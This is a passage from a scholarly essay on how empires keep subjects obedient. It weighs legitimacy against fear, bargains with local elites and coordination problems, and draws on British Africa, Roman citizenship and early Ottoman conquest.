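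Uganda developed differently because one intermediary was much stronger. British forces helped the kingdom of Buganda defeat its old rival, Bunyoro, and annex some of its land. In 1963, a year after independence, Buganda's king became president of Uganda. Milton Obote, the prime minister, who came from the north, found the king too powerful to rule through and forced him into exile in 1966.

Evidence on how typical despotic chiefs were comes from *African Political Institutions and the Impact of Colonialism*, for which Bolt, Gardner and colleagues (2022) collected data on 463 local treasuries in eleven British territories, mostly from surveys of the late 1940s. They classified the "native authorities", the basic units of local government, by who held power.

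| Form of native authority | Share |
|---|---|
| Chief alone | 17% |
| Chief and council | 35% |
| Council alone | 48% |

Under colonial rule, chiefs who ruled alone were found mostly in the few areas where precolonial rulers had been unconstrained. Bolt and colleagues argue that creating despots where none had existed was a poor way to save money, since it provoked discontent and expensive revolts. Where officials changed local institutions, they usually enlarged councils.

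These figures are strong evidence against the claim that Britain created despots everywhere, but weaker evidence about how chiefs behaved, because a council can exist without restraining anyone. Bolt and colleagues reply that hereditary title-holders or popularly chosen members dominated nearly all councils, and that areas with a recognised council spent a smaller share of their money on officials' salaries. The surveys also come from late in the colonial period, and their statistics leave out Sierra Leone because the source lacked enough detail. Mamdani's charge may therefore be right about some colonies but not about British Africa as a whole.

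Myerson accepts much of the charge but denies that despotism followed from Lugard's strategy. One of Lugard's principles was cooperation, which Myerson takes to mean giving every significant group in a district a share of power. A broad council that chose the chief and could hold him to account would have met this principle better than a despot. This reading of Lugard is generous, since he called an emir's authority over his people "absolute" and looked for individuals who could serve as autocratic chiefs even in eastern Nigeria, where people had no tradition of hereditary monarchs. Myerson himself suspects that officials who wanted to stay in control may have seen a despot as a more reliable tool than a council.

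A chief who lacked local legitimacy was easier to instruct but could do less for the government. Lugard warned that a man whom the people disliked, or who was not the recognised heir, would struggle to assert his authority and be afraid to check abuses in case he lost his few supporters. The government would then have to supply the force itself, which was the expense that indirect rule was supposed to avoid.

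## The view that fear and the lack of an alternative are enough

Lugard expected an unpopular chief to need a lot of force behind him. Sceptics about legitimacy think the threat of force is usually enough, because even a subject who hates the ruler gains nothing by defying him alone. On this view, an empire can last, whatever its subjects believe about its right to rule, as long as they are afraid and nobody has organised a better alternative.

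### Different reasons for the same obedience

In *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, Marquez (2015) argues that social scientists who explain obedience by legitimacy are lumping together very different mechanisms, some of them incompatible, and would do better to describe each one separately.

Suppose four peasants pay the same tax. One thinks God chose the emperor, one expects safe roads in return, one does what his neighbours do, and one fears his neighbours would report him if he didn't pay. An observer could call the emperor legitimate in all four households. But if the emperor lost a battle, only the first might stop paying, and if the police collapsed, only the fourth might.

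Marquez's objection is weaker against an account that explains how legitimacy leads people to obey. In *Legitimacy in Autocracies*, Gerschewski uses the word only where people think the ruler's claim is justified and obey from a sense of obligation. He excludes opportunists, who oppose a regime privately and support it in public. Opportunists are hard to tell from believers, and surveys are little help where an honest answer is dangerous. Some critics complain that legitimacy becomes visible only once a ruler has lost it.

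Some peoples seem to have obeyed rulers without thinking them good. Farley (2013), in *Aztec Legitimacy*, quotes Marquez on the Mexica, who dominated the Aztec Empire. According to the Florentine Codex, a major source on their culture, they said that a newly chosen ruler was already "our lord, our executioner and our enemy". Marquez thinks this shows how poorly Western ideas of legitimacy fit most historical cases. But the Mexica had chosen this man and were urging him to be kind, so they may have thought him both dangerous and entitled to rule. They were also speaking of their own ruler, and the peoples they had conquered may have seen him differently.

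### Why unhappy ministers stay loyal

The political scientist Adam Przeworski thinks a regime lasts as long as nobody has organised an alternative that people would prefer. He doubts that private beliefs decide whether it survives, and Gerschewski quotes his remark that "isolated individuals do not shake political orders".

In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, Przeworski considers a member of the ruling group who is thinking of breaking with it. The outcome for him depends on how many colleagues do the same. With invented numbers, his choice might look like this:

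| | Enough others break away | Too few others break away |
|---|---|---|
| He breaks away | 10 | −10 |
| He stays loyal | −5 | 5 |

He should break away if he thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that enough others will too. At 40 per cent, breaking away is worth −2 on average and staying is worth 1. At 60 per cent, breaking away is worth 2 and staying −1. His best choice changes with his expectations, even though his interests stay the same.

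A dying leader, an economic crisis or a rumour can therefore split a government. Przeworski counts a loss of legitimacy among these signals, but only if it shows in mass unrest or disobedience, because ministers cannot see private disgust.

Rulers may therefore fear even harmless choices. In 1965 the Polish authorities let villagers replace the official candidates for the lowest rural councils. A study Przeworski co-wrote found that the replacements had almost the same party affiliations as the original candidates, and that nothing in the process threatened the regime. The party leadership still would not tolerate the uncertainty, and critics called the study Trotskyite, anarcho-syndicalist and revisionist.

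Przeworski adds that most dictatorships had fallen only through foreign or civil wars, because a united ruling group can meet unrest with force. He was writing about a decade before the communist governments of eastern Europe fell with little fighting.

### How one missing person can stop a revolt

Ordinary subjects face a similar problem. Suppose ten people hate their ruler, and each will rebel once a certain number of others have. The boldest will act alone, the next needs one companion, the next needs two, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs nine. When the boldest rebels, the second person joins him, then the third, and soon all ten have rebelled.

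If the second person needs two companions instead of one, the boldest person still goes out, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people. He remains alone, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter devised the original example in 1978, using a hundred people. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition. A revolt reaches everyone if, for each number *L* from 0 to one less than the size of the group, more than *L* people have a threshold of *L* or lower. The altered group fails this condition at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold that low. A group of ten people also fails it if each would follow a single rebel but none would revolt first. Nobody in that group revolts, even though their average threshold of only 1 makes them much readier to revolt than the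 other groups.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real opinion of a regime because stating it is dangerous. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses this idea to explain where thresholds come from. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending. They ignore the benefits of a better government, since one person's choice has almost no effect on whether it comes. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes safer, and those who dislike the regime most switch first.

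In one of Kuran's examples, the tipping point is 20 per cent. If people expect the opposition to have less support than that, it dwindles to nothing, and if they expect more, it grows until everyone has joined. Support is weighted by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote district. Kuran then makes the population more discontented, until a fifth of it wants complete change. The tipping point falls to 15 per cent, but everybody still supports the government in public. In the rule of thumb for obedience, this means that the felt duty *m* can disappear without any visible effect.

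Iran is Kuran's most important case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study found the shah's position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive. A few years earlier, most politically important Iranians had rushed to join the shah's new party, and later accounts reported that many had resented it. The surprise is well documented, but it is harder to establish that Iranians had been hiding their hatred of the shah. Kuran himself warns that after a revolution people exaggerate how early they turned against the old regime.

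The example of the ten rebels is also too exact, because it assumes that people will never act until enough others have. In Macy and Evtushenko's model, people behave slightly at random. In one version, someone who normally waits for a fifth of the group has about a 2 per cent chance of acting in a given round even if nobody else has. Small gaps in the thresholds then matter less, and a revolt can start where nobody was willing to go first. A ruler who relies on people staying quiet therefore has to deal quickly with those who speak out.

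### Ruling people who only pretend

Subjects can pretend to accept their rulers for a long time. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott contrasts how subordinates behave in front of the powerful with what they say among themselves. He draws on accounts of slaves, serfs and low-caste Indians, and on his own fieldwork in a Malaysian village, where poor people were polite to rich farmers and scathing behind their backs. Official records mostly preserve the politeness, so historians may mistake it for consent.

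Scott's evidence also suggests a drawback to ruling without popular belief in the ruler's legitimacy. The same villagers never rebelled, but they pilfered, worked slowly and cheated on an official grain tithe, and the authorities did not get all that they demanded.

Some rulers openly demand pretence. In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen argues that Hafiz al-Asad's regime in Syria needed people only to act as if they believed its propaganda, which called Asad, among other things, the country's "premier pharmacist". Anyone who repeated an obvious absurdity showed his neighbours that the regime could make him do it, and became an accomplice in its power over them. Gerschewski adds that this behaviour turned into a habit of obedience. If Wedeen is right, a ruler can get public reverence without earning it through fair courts or good services.

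### Can conquest of an industrial country pay?

The political scientist Peter Liberman took the sceptical view furthest. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), he argued that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can profit from occupying a modern nation, with Nazi-occupied Europe as a leading case. Many earlier writers had thought modern nations too patriotic, and their economies too complex, to exploit profitably.

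Industrial societies produce far more than they need for survival, so an occupier has more to take. Townspeople depend on wages and bought food, so they cannot easily withdraw from the economy. Railways, telephones and files let a small force watch a large population. Even patriots have reason to wait for someone else to resist first, because a saboteur risks his own life for a benefit that everyone would share. Factory owners and officials also have a lot to lose by resisting.

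In the invented province, checking a household cost 20. If its people worked for wages, payroll records might cut that cost to 1. By the rule of thumb, the ruler would still need 250,000 checks without any felt duty, but they would cost only 250,000, or 2.5 per cent of the revenue. A felt duty worth 6 would then save him 150,000 a year instead of 3 million, so he would have little reason to spend money on earning it.

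Liberman's argument depends on the conqueror's willingness to use severe violence. It is strongest for occupations of a few years, when the army is still present and people can hope for rescue from outside. It is less clear that the same methods would work for a century.

### The enforcers can refuse

Those who stress legitimacy reply that somebody has to carry out the threats. Ingold and Paul (2014) use Jean-Jacques Rousseau's version of this point as the motto of *Multiple Legitimitäten*. Rousseau wrote that even the strongest man cannot remain master for ever unless he turns force into right and obedience into duty.

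The revolution of February 1917 in Petrograd, then Russia's capital, shows how much depends on the soldiers. The regiments that normally protected the tsar were away at the front, and most of their replacements were raw recruits who shared the mood of the townspeople. Kuran recounts that these units collapsed when they met the crowds, and that the dynasty fell within four days. In Iran, Khomeini understood the danger that the shah's 700,000 soldiers posed to his movement, and he told his followers to appeal to the soldiers' hearts, even if the soldiers fired on them.

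A sceptic can answer that soldiers also wait for one another to act, and that pay and discipline may keep them obedient even if they don't believe in the regime. Kuran cites the economist Gordon Tullock, who observed that horribly inefficient regimes such as Albania's and North Korea's tend to survive while their elites remain united. Albania's communist government fell a few years later, and North Korea's is still in power. Neither case shows whether elites stay united because they believe in the regime or because they profit from it.

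People who hide their opposition also mislead the ruler. Kuran returned to this problem in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that eastern Europeans gave governments they despised an "aura of invincibility" by hiding their dislike. Such a ruler cannot tell how close he is to the tipping point, and he may pass it by loosening his control. The shah gave the press more freedom and let civilians in military courts have open trials, which Kuran thinks helped the opposition to grow. A ruler with real support could make such reforms more safely.

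According to Gerschewski, even Nazi Germany invested heavily in finding out what its people really thought. This is evidence that rulers who use terror still care about opinion, though they may only want a warning of trouble. Rule by fear may collapse suddenly, but it can still last for years, and that may be enough for a ruler with a short time horizon.

### A dictator who buys loyalty and repression

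The economist Ronald Wintrobe takes a middle position in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). In his model, a dictator gains power through loyalty and repression, and has to pay for both. He counts as loyalty not only support based on belief but also support that people give in the hope of jobs, contracts or favours.

Suppose power equals loyalty multiplied by repression, and a ruler needs 16 units of power to stay in office. If he has 4 units of loyalty, he must buy 4 of repression. If prosperity raises loyalty to 8, he needs only 2. Wintrobe calls this kind of ruler a "tinpot": he wants just enough power to keep his job and spends the rest of the revenue on himself. A totalitarian ruler wants as much power as he can get. He responds to the same prosperity by repressing more, because each unit of repression produces more power when loyalty is high.

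Multiplying the two assumes that a ruler to whom nobody is loyal has no power. Sceptics would say that a ruler can do without the loyalty of ordinary subjects, but this is harder to say of guards and soldiers. Wintrobe also describes a "dictator's dilemma". The more people fear the dictator, the more they all profess loyalty, and the less he knows about whose support he needs to buy.

### Where the three views disagree

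The dispute comes down to several questions that historical and experimental evidence can help to answer:

- **Does sharing rights with subjects make them cheaper to rule?** Those who stress legitimacy expect it to. Those who stress bargains expect most of the gain to come from the local elites.
- **Can a ruler keep subjects openly unequal and still rule them cheaply?** If so, equal treatment is unnecessary, though subjects may still have thought the arrangement fair by their own standards.
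- **Do foreign conquerors last longer when they win acceptance?** A long-lived dynasty that never won it would count against Hechter.
- **How long can terror pay?** Flight, deaths and dishonest agents may reduce the ruler's takings before anyone rebels.
- **How much can a conqueror extract from people who hate him?** Liberman expects a great deal from an industrial society, while those who stress bargains would ask how much of it local officials collected.
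- **What do intermediaries contribute?** They may supply mainly information and labour, or people may obey them because of their own standing.
- **What changes before an empire falls?** Subjects may have stopped believing in it, or they may never have believed in it and only now see a chance of success.
- **How many willing helpers does a ruler need?** If he needs many, he has to keep their loyalty even when he can ignore everyone else's opinion.

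## Did sharing citizenship buy loyalty? Rome from the Social War to Caracalla

Rome is the best-known empire to have shared its citizenship with the people it conquered. Between 90 BC and AD 212, first the Italians and then almost all the free inhabitants of the empire became Roman citizens. If legitimacy makes rule cheaper, people who became citizens should have needed fewer garrisons and rebelled less often than people who did not.

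### Soldiers instead of tribute

By the middle of the third century BC, Rome controlled the Italian peninsula, largely through treaties with towns and peoples that kept their own governments. These allies sent Rome soldiers instead of tribute. Carlà-Uhink explains in *(Re-)Founding Italy* (2019) that in return they received protection in the provinces and could profit from their tie to a powerful city. By 218 BC, three allied soldiers served for every two Romans.

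Rome's system of alliances cost it very little to run. Bradley, in *State formation and the Social War*, notes that under the treaties, allied authorities were expected to keep records of their fighting men and their people's wealth, and that some towns struck coins to pay their contingents. The allied notables thus did the monitoring that obedience required and paid for it themselves. In return, Rome helped them against uprisings by their own people, as at Volsinii in 264 BC.

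Roman magistrates could still treat these men with contempt. In a speech of 123 BC, the tribune Gaius Gracchus described a consul's wife who wanted to use the men's baths at Teanum Sidicinum, a town north of Naples. She complained that the town's officials had taken too long to clear the men out and that the baths were dirty. The consul had Marcus Marius, the most distinguished man in the town, stripped and whipped in the forum. After hearing of this, nearby Cales banned anyone from using the town's baths while a Roman magistrate was there. Unlike Roman citizens, allies had no right of appeal against such a beating.

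### The allies go to war

Reformers in Rome proposed several times to give the Italians citizenship. Appian, in *Civil Wars*, written in the second century AD, says a proposal of 125 BC made them want to be "partners in the hegemony instead of subjects". The Senate sent the proposer away to command an army. In 91 BC the tribune Marcus Livius Drusus tried again, and someone killed him. Soon afterwards the people of Asculum, near the Adriatic, killed a Roman official who had come to threaten them, and then every other Roman in the town.

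Much of central and southern Italy joined the revolt, which became known as the Social War, from *socii*, the Latin for allies. The rebels fielded about 100,000 men, besides the guards in each town, and many had learned to fight in Rome's armies. They sent envoys to complain that they had helped to build the empire but could not become citizens. The Senate refused to discuss the matter until the rebels repented.

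Within about a year Rome had conceded most of what its Italian allies asked. A law of 90 BC offered citizenship to allies who had stayed loyal or who promptly laid down their arms, and another of 89 BC extended it to more Italians. The Etruscans, who had been close to revolt, gladly accepted. Appian judged that the offer strengthened the loyalty of faithful allies, steadied the waverers and gave the rebels hope of the same treatment. By 88 BC, only the Samnites and Lucanians in the south were still holding out in any numbers, and they received citizenship a little later.

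Rome's offer of citizenship seems to have worked, but Rome was also winning the war. The Hirpini, a people of the southern Apennines, gave up in 89 BC, while the offer was open. They had also just seen the Roman general Sulla set fire to the wooden walls of one of their towns, plunder it, and spare the others that surrendered.

### Did the Italians want to be Romans?

The historian Henrik Mouritsen argued in 1998 that the Italian rebels fought to be free of Rome. Appian wrote two centuries after the war, when provincials prized citizenship, and may have assumed that the Italians had always wanted it. Mouritsen found traces of another tradition, in which the rebels meant to destroy Roman power. He also gave more weight to their anger at Roman plans to reclaim public land that they were farming. The rebels did set up their own capital, with a senate of 500, and one of their coins shows the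 Italian bull goring the Roman wolf.

If Mouritsen is right, Rome ended a war of independence by making the defeated Italian allies citizens. The revolt would then be poor evidence that people rebel because a ruler denies them equal status.

Bradley replies that Cicero, who lived through the war as a young man, reported an eyewitness account of a meeting between the Roman commander Pompeius Strabo and the rebel leader Vettius Scato. According to Cicero, the allies wanted to join the Roman state, not take it from the Romans. The speech accusing them of planning to destroy Rome attacked their alleged sympathisers at a trial, so its author had strong reason to exaggerate. Carlà-Uhink credits Mouritsen with showing that Italian unification was not inevitable, but adds that most later studies still regard citizenship as a major aim.

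The evidence favours this view for many of the leaders, though the rebels need not all have wanted the same thing. A landowner could hope to hold office in Rome, while a small farmer may have cared more about his land or protection from beatings by officials. Bradley also counts a share in the profits of empire and independence among the likely motives. Citizenship would have met most of these demands, which may be why it divided the rebels so effectively.

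### Votes that came too late to count

The Romans tried to give the Italians citizenship without giving them much power. Citizens voted in 35 districts called tribes, and each tribe cast a single vote. According to Appian, the Romans put the new citizens into ten additional tribes that voted last. With 45 tribes, 23 made a majority, so the old tribes could settle a question before the new citizens voted. France also limited colonial votes, by different methods, after it extended citizenship to its colonial subjects in 1946.

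In 88 BC the tribune Sulpicius proposed to spread the new citizens across all the tribes, where they would outnumber the old ones. The two sides fought with sticks and stones, and his supporters killed a consul's son. Sulpicius passed his law, and the assembly then transferred Sulla's command in a lucrative eastern war to his rival Marius. Sulla responded by marching his army on Rome. Sharing citizenship had helped bring peace with the Italians, but the distribution of the new voters helped cause another civil war among Romans the following year.

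Registration was slow as well. According to Frank, in *Roman Census Statistics*, the Republican census probably counted all male citizens over seventeen, including the poor and freed slaves. The list published by CSUN, California State University, Northridge, gives these totals:

| Census | Citizens counted |
|---|---|
| 115/14 BC | 394,336 |
| 86/85 BC | 463,000 |
| 70/69 BC | 910,000 |

The small rise by 86/85 suggests that officials had not yet enrolled most of the Italians, and Carlà-Uhink dates the end of the process to 70 BC. All the totals are uncertain, because copyists made mistakes with numbers and some counts may have been incomplete, but a doubling is too large to explain by births.

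The settlement held in the longer run. Italians fought in many later civil wars, but after the 80s BC they fought for one Roman faction or another and no longer tried to break away from Rome. One man who may have helped to lead the revolt even rose to high office there. Appian mentions a senator named Statius who had been influential among the Samnites during the Social War, and Bradley thinks he was probably on the rebel side. The winners of a later civil war condemned Statius to death in 43 BC, when he was 80.

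### Better tax collection without citizenship

Rome treated its overseas provinces differently, taking tribute from them. By 167 BC it was rich enough to stop collecting the direct tax on its own citizens in Italy. Levi's point about short time horizons helps explain why provincials fared badly. Governors usually served only a year or two, so they had even less reason than the tax companies to leave anything for later. In 88 BC King Mithridates of Pontus invaded the province of Asia, in what is now western Turkey, and ordered its towns to kill the Romans and Italians living there. Ancient writers put the dead at 80,000.

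The emperors thought further ahead, since they hoped to leave the provinces to their heirs. They gradually moved the collection of direct taxes from the companies to town councils. Asia then stayed largely quiet for more than two centuries, although most of its people were still not citizens. The end of the plunder may therefore explain some of the loyalty that historians credit to Rome's generosity with citizenship.

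### How a provincial became a Roman

Besson (2017), in *Fifty Years before the Antonine Constitution*, argues that in the second century AD citizenship was still a reward for service or fidelity to Rome, and hard to obtain. Many western towns had Latin rights, under which a man who served as a town magistrate became a Roman citizen, along with his close relatives. Some towns later had a broader version that gave citizenship to every councillor. The same class of men collected the tax and held expensive offices, so Rome rewarded its intermediaries partly with status.

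Lavan (2016), in *The Spread of Roman Citizenship, 14-212 CE*, estimates that there were 100 to 120 Latin communities in AD 14 and 600 to 1,000 by 212. Each produced few citizens. If a town has six magistrates a year and each man holds two posts in his career, three men take office for the first time each year. If two of them are sons of earlier magistrates, the town produces one new citizen family a year.

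A poorer man could join the auxiliaries, the army units that recruited non-citizens, and become a citizen after about 25 years of service. Until AD 140 his children usually became citizens too. This reward required little of the emperor, because he granted it only at the end of a soldier's service and many recruits died before then. Lavan assumes that between 35 and 55 per cent of recruits survived to the end of their service.

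The emperor could also enfranchise individuals. A bronze tablet from Banasa, in Morocco, records that between 161 and 169 the emperors Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus granted citizenship to a tribal notable called Julianus and to his wife and four children. The family still had to pay its taxes. Besson thinks the emperors wanted to keep the region's Berber tribes quiet through diplomacy instead of troops.

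In 177 Julianus's son had to apply again, for his own wife and children. Without a special right of marriage, the children of a Roman father and a foreign mother were foreigners, and a foreigner could not inherit under a Roman will. The Greek travel writer Pausanias says that such fathers had to leave their property to strangers or let it go to the emperor, until Antoninus Pius changed the rule. A newly Roman family therefore had good reason to stay friendly with the governor, who forwarded these requests.

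The orator Aelius Aristides, from a leading family in Asia Minor, described the result in a speech at Rome in about 155. He told the emperors that they needed no garrisons in the cities because "the most important and powerful people in each place guard their countries for you". Aristides was flattering the emperor, and the speech shows the outlook of his own class better than that of the people it governed. He divided the empire into citizens, whom he described as the nobler and more powerful part, and subjects.

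### Gauls in the Senate and priests of the emperor

In AD 48 leading men from Gaul who were already citizens asked for the right to hold office in Rome. Some senators objected that the Gauls' ancestors had fought Julius Caesar. The emperor Claudius replied in a speech, part of which survives on a bronze tablet from Lyon. In the historian Tacitus's version, he argued that Sparta and Athens had lost their empires because they excluded the people they conquered as foreigners, whereas Rome's founder had turned enemies into citizens in a single day. The Senate admitted the Aedui, longtime allies of Rome from central Gaul, before the rest.

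Claudius also claimed that the Gauls had been loyal since Caesar's conquest, but Tacitus describes a Gallic revolt over debt and tribute in AD 21. Its leaders, Julius Florus and Julius Sacrovir, came from families that had held Roman citizenship for generations. Another citizen, Julius Civilis, led the major Batavian revolt on the Rhine in 69. Lavan notes that citizens led many of the provincial revolts of the first century. Such men used their influence against Rome even though citizenship gave them something to lose.

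Emperor worship gave notables another kind of office. In 12 BC, while a census was causing unrest in Gaul, the Romans dedicated an altar to Rome and Augustus at Lyon. Delegates from the Gallic peoples met there each year and chose a priest. The first was an Aeduan, Gaius Julius Vercondaridubnus, whose name shows that he was already a Roman citizen. In the east, cities competed for the honour of hosting a temple to the emperor. In AD 26, eleven of them sent delegations to Rome to argue for a temple to Tiberius, and Smyrna won.

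No one can tell how many of these people believed the emperor was divine. Their public reverence may have shown only that nobody dared to refuse it, as with the cult of Asad in Syria. But the cult also offered rewards. A rich man gained rank by serving as a priest, and competition for temples fed the rivalry between cities that, as Nexon pointed out, Rome exploited.

### How many provincials were citizens before 212?

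Historians long tried to answer this from the names on inscriptions, but most of the poor left none. Lavan instead built a model of the ways in which people became citizens, adding grants to whole towns and the freeing of slaves by citizen owners to the three routes above. The model starts in AD 14, when 4 to 7 per cent of free provincials were citizens, and works forward year by year to 212. It has 41 inputs, and for the uncertain ones Lavan set a lowest and a highest plausible value. Some of the ranges are very wide:

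| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Population of the provinces in AD 14 | 33 million | 48 million |
| Slaves as a share of the population | 6% | 20% |
| Share of slaves freed by age 60 | 10% | 75% |
| Grants to individuals per day | 0.1 | 10 |

With every input set to the extreme that produced the fewest citizens, Lavan's model estimated that 7 per cent of free provincials were citizens in 212. The opposite settings gave 85 per cent. Neither figure is likely, because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. Lavan therefore had a computer run the model 50,000 times, each time picking a random value for each uncertain input within its range. High values for some inputs usually offset low values for others, and 95 per cent of the runs gave a share between 15 and 33 per cent. The average across all runs was 23 per cent.

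The result depends on the ranges Lavan chose. He left out a much higher estimate of the number of citizens overseas in AD 14, which would raise the share, and much higher estimates of the total population, which would lower it. But he generally chose assumptions that exaggerated the spread of citizenship, so the upper limit of about a third is fairly secure.

The army spread citizenship less than scholars had thought. In *The army and the spread of Roman citizenship*, Lavan (2019) used the bronze certificates issued to veterans to estimate that 0.9 to 1.6 million soldiers and their children gained citizenship through military service between AD 14 and 212. That is about 4,500 to 8,100 people a year, in provinces with tens of millions of inhabitants.

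At least two-thirds of free provincials obeyed Rome for two centuries without being Roman citizens. Some may have hoped to become citizens, or respected a magistrate who was one. But councillors and their families made up only 1 or 2 per cent of the free population, and most peasants had no realistic prospect of joining them. The evidence for the early empire fits a bargain with useful people better than a general sharing of citizenship.

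### Why did Caracalla make almost everyone a citizen?

In 212 or early 213, the emperor Caracalla granted citizenship to nearly all the free people of the empire. Cassius Dio, a senator who lived under him, said that Caracalla claimed to be honouring his subjects but really wanted money, since only citizens paid inheritance tax. Caracalla also doubled the tax to 10 per cent and ended the exemption for close heirs, which makes the charge plausible. But Dio hated him, and most of the new citizens had little to leave.

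A damaged papyrus in Giessen, Germany, probably preserves part of the edict. In the usual reconstruction, Caracalla thanks the gods for saving him and wants to bring them more worshippers. He had recently murdered his brother and co-emperor, Geta, and claimed to have escaped a plot. *Algunas cuestiones en torno a la promulgación de la Constitutio Antoniniana* argues that his legal advisers wanted one law for all and a closer union with the eastern provinces. The historian Peter Garnsey, quoted by Besson, called the edict "an accident of history".

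None of these explanations requires pressure from below, and there is no sign that provincials had demanded the grant as the Italians had. It gave them rights in private law and some protection in court but no share in power, because the emperors had long since taken elections away from the popular assemblies. Many people adopted Caracalla's family name, Aurelius, and used it on their inscriptions. Lavan reads this as a sign that they welcomed the change, since they probably had a choice.

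### Quiet Gaul and rebellious Judaea

The Jewish revolts show how expensive an unwilling province could be. Jews rebelled in Judaea in 66 and 132, and in Egypt, Cyrene and Cyprus in 115. Before the first revolt, Rome had accommodated their religion by letting the priests in Jerusalem sacrifice for the emperor's welfare instead of worshipping him. Then the governor Gessius Florus took money from the Temple. According to the Jewish historian Josephus, he also whipped and crucified Jews who held Roman equestrian rank. The priests stopped the sacrifices, and the war began. Afterwards Rome kept a legion in Judaea, and later two, out of about thirty in the whole empire.

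Josephus has the Jewish king Agrippa contrast this restlessness with Gaul, which obeyed 1,200 soldiers, and with the 500 cities of Asia, which had no garrison. These figures fit the theory that an empire costs less to hold when its subjects accept its rule, but the Gauls also lived within reach of the large army on the Rhine. When Julius Vindex, a governor from a Gallic family, rebelled against Nero in 68, the Rhine legions destroyed his forces.

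Citizenship cannot explain the contrast between Asia and Judaea, because few people in either province were Roman citizens in the first century. The historian Martin Goodman argues that the rich Judaeans through whom Rome governed had little standing among their own people. If he is right, they were of little use to Rome, just as Lugard expected an unpopular chief to be of little use to the British.

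Even where citizens were numerous and loyal, it is hard to say whether citizenship or loyalty came first. The emperors gave citizenship to towns and families that had already proved useful. These people also owned land, held office and relied on Roman courts and soldiers to protect them, so they would have had good reasons to support the empire without the grant. The best test would compare similar towns, only some of which received citizenship, but loyalty influenced which towns the emperors chose.

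### Rebels who still called themselves Roman

Caracalla's edict removed this selection problem, but it left almost no non-citizens for comparison. Within fifty years invasion, disease and civil war had brought the empire close to collapse. Lavan suggests that mass citizenship may have helped hold it together.

In 260, the year the Persians captured the emperor Valerian, Postumus, a commander on the Rhine, took power in Gaul. He and his successors ruled Gaul and Britain, and for a time Spain, until 274. In the east, Zenobia, the widow of the ruler of Palmyra in Syria, had taken Egypt by the end of 270 in the name of her son Vaballathus. Neither regime revived a kingdom from before the Roman conquest. Postumus called himself emperor, appointed consuls and issued Roman coins. Vaballathus's early coins carried the head of Aurelian, the emperor in Rome, as well as his own, and he took the full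 imperial title only when Aurelian was marching against him.

These rebels seem to have accepted the Roman idea of government while rejecting the reigning emperor. That kind of loyalty did not protect his revenue, since he lost the breakaway provinces' taxes for years. It may have helped his rivals, who could use familiar titles and laws to win over officials and soldiers. The rebels also had a practical reason to keep Roman forms of government, because Postumus depended on Roman troops who expected Roman pay.

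Caracalla's edict did not create this habit. In AD 70, when few Gauls were citizens, the rebel Julius Sabinus proclaimed himself Caesar. Two centuries later, the shared forms did make reunion easier for men at the top. Tetricus, the last of the Gallic emperors, surrendered to Aurelian in 274 and went on to govern a district of southern Italy.

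## Can subjects be kept unequal and still be ruled cheaply? The Ottoman Empire

Caracalla's edict made almost every free Roman subject a citizen. The Ottoman sultans, who later held much of the same territory, ruled for more than five centuries before promising their subjects equality. Their state began around 1300 as a small Muslim principality in north-western Anatolia, took Constantinople (now Istanbul) in 1453 and lasted until 1922. About two-thirds of its people were Muslims, but Christians were the majority in much of the Balkans. Christians and Jews could keep their religion and property. In return they paid a special tax, and their testimony counted for less than a Muslim's in an Islamic court.

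### Conquered lords who kept their land

The early sultans usually annexed a country in two stages. Inalcik (1954), in *Ottoman Methods of Conquest*, traces this practice back to the founder of the dynasty. The local ruler first became a vassal, as the Byzantine emperor did in 1373. The sultan removed the native dynasty and governed directly only later. Bayezid I tried to go faster in the 1390s, and his empire fell apart when the Central Asian conqueror Timur defeated him in 1402. Inalcik blames the haste, and Bayezid's immediate successors returned to the slower method.

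Under direct rule, officials went from village to village recording people, fields and vineyards. The sultan then granted the taxes of particular villages to cavalrymen, who had to fight for him in return. Such a grant was called a timar, and the sultan could take it back. Many of the men who received one had served the rulers he had just defeated, and some were still Christians:

| District | Year | Timar holders | Christians among them |
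|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 1431 | 335 | 60 (18%) |
| Thessaly | 1455 | 182 | 36 (20%) |
| Braničevo, Serbia | 1468 | 125 | 62 (50%) |

One register records that a Christian named Ivradko received part of a timar that a man called Mehmed had lost, because Ivradko had been a cavalryman and had proved his devotion to the sultan. Inalcik thinks that promises of such grants persuaded many Christian garrisons to surrender their castles without a fight. The sultan then demolished many of the castles so that he did not have to man them and local lords could not use them.

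The greatest families lost the most land, and some of them resisted. The Albanian survey of 1431 set off a long struggle, later led by Scanderbeg, a member of one such family. Most of the others slowly became Muslims. The government did not require conversion, but Christians had to convert to become provincial governors. By the sixteenth century, Christian timar holders were so rare that people were shocked to find one. According to Schmitt, these medieval Balkan arrangements faded in the same period, when the conquest of Syria and Egypt made the empire less Balkan.

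Christian peasants therefore stayed unequal while the families best able to lead them in revolt joined the ruling class. Sharing the sultan's religion did not guarantee loyalty either. The Muslim nobles of Karaman, in central Anatolia, repeatedly sided with his foreign enemies. The sultan confirmed them in their lands and later gave their descendants timars elsewhere, where they had no local following. In one newly annexed province, 35 of the 155 timar holders came from Karaman.

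### What inequality was worth to the sultan

Adult non-Muslim men paid a poll tax, the *cizye*, which judges recorded in separate registers. The tax was one of the treasury's main sources of cash. Since converts stopped paying it, the government had a financial reason to let Christians keep their religion.

Because burdens were unequal, the sultan could also grant exemptions as favours. Christians who guarded fortresses and mountain passes were exempt from some taxes, and several places, including Ioannina and Chios, surrendered on terms that spared them the levy of boys. An exemption cost him revenue but did not require him to pay out cash, and he could withdraw it if a village became disloyal.

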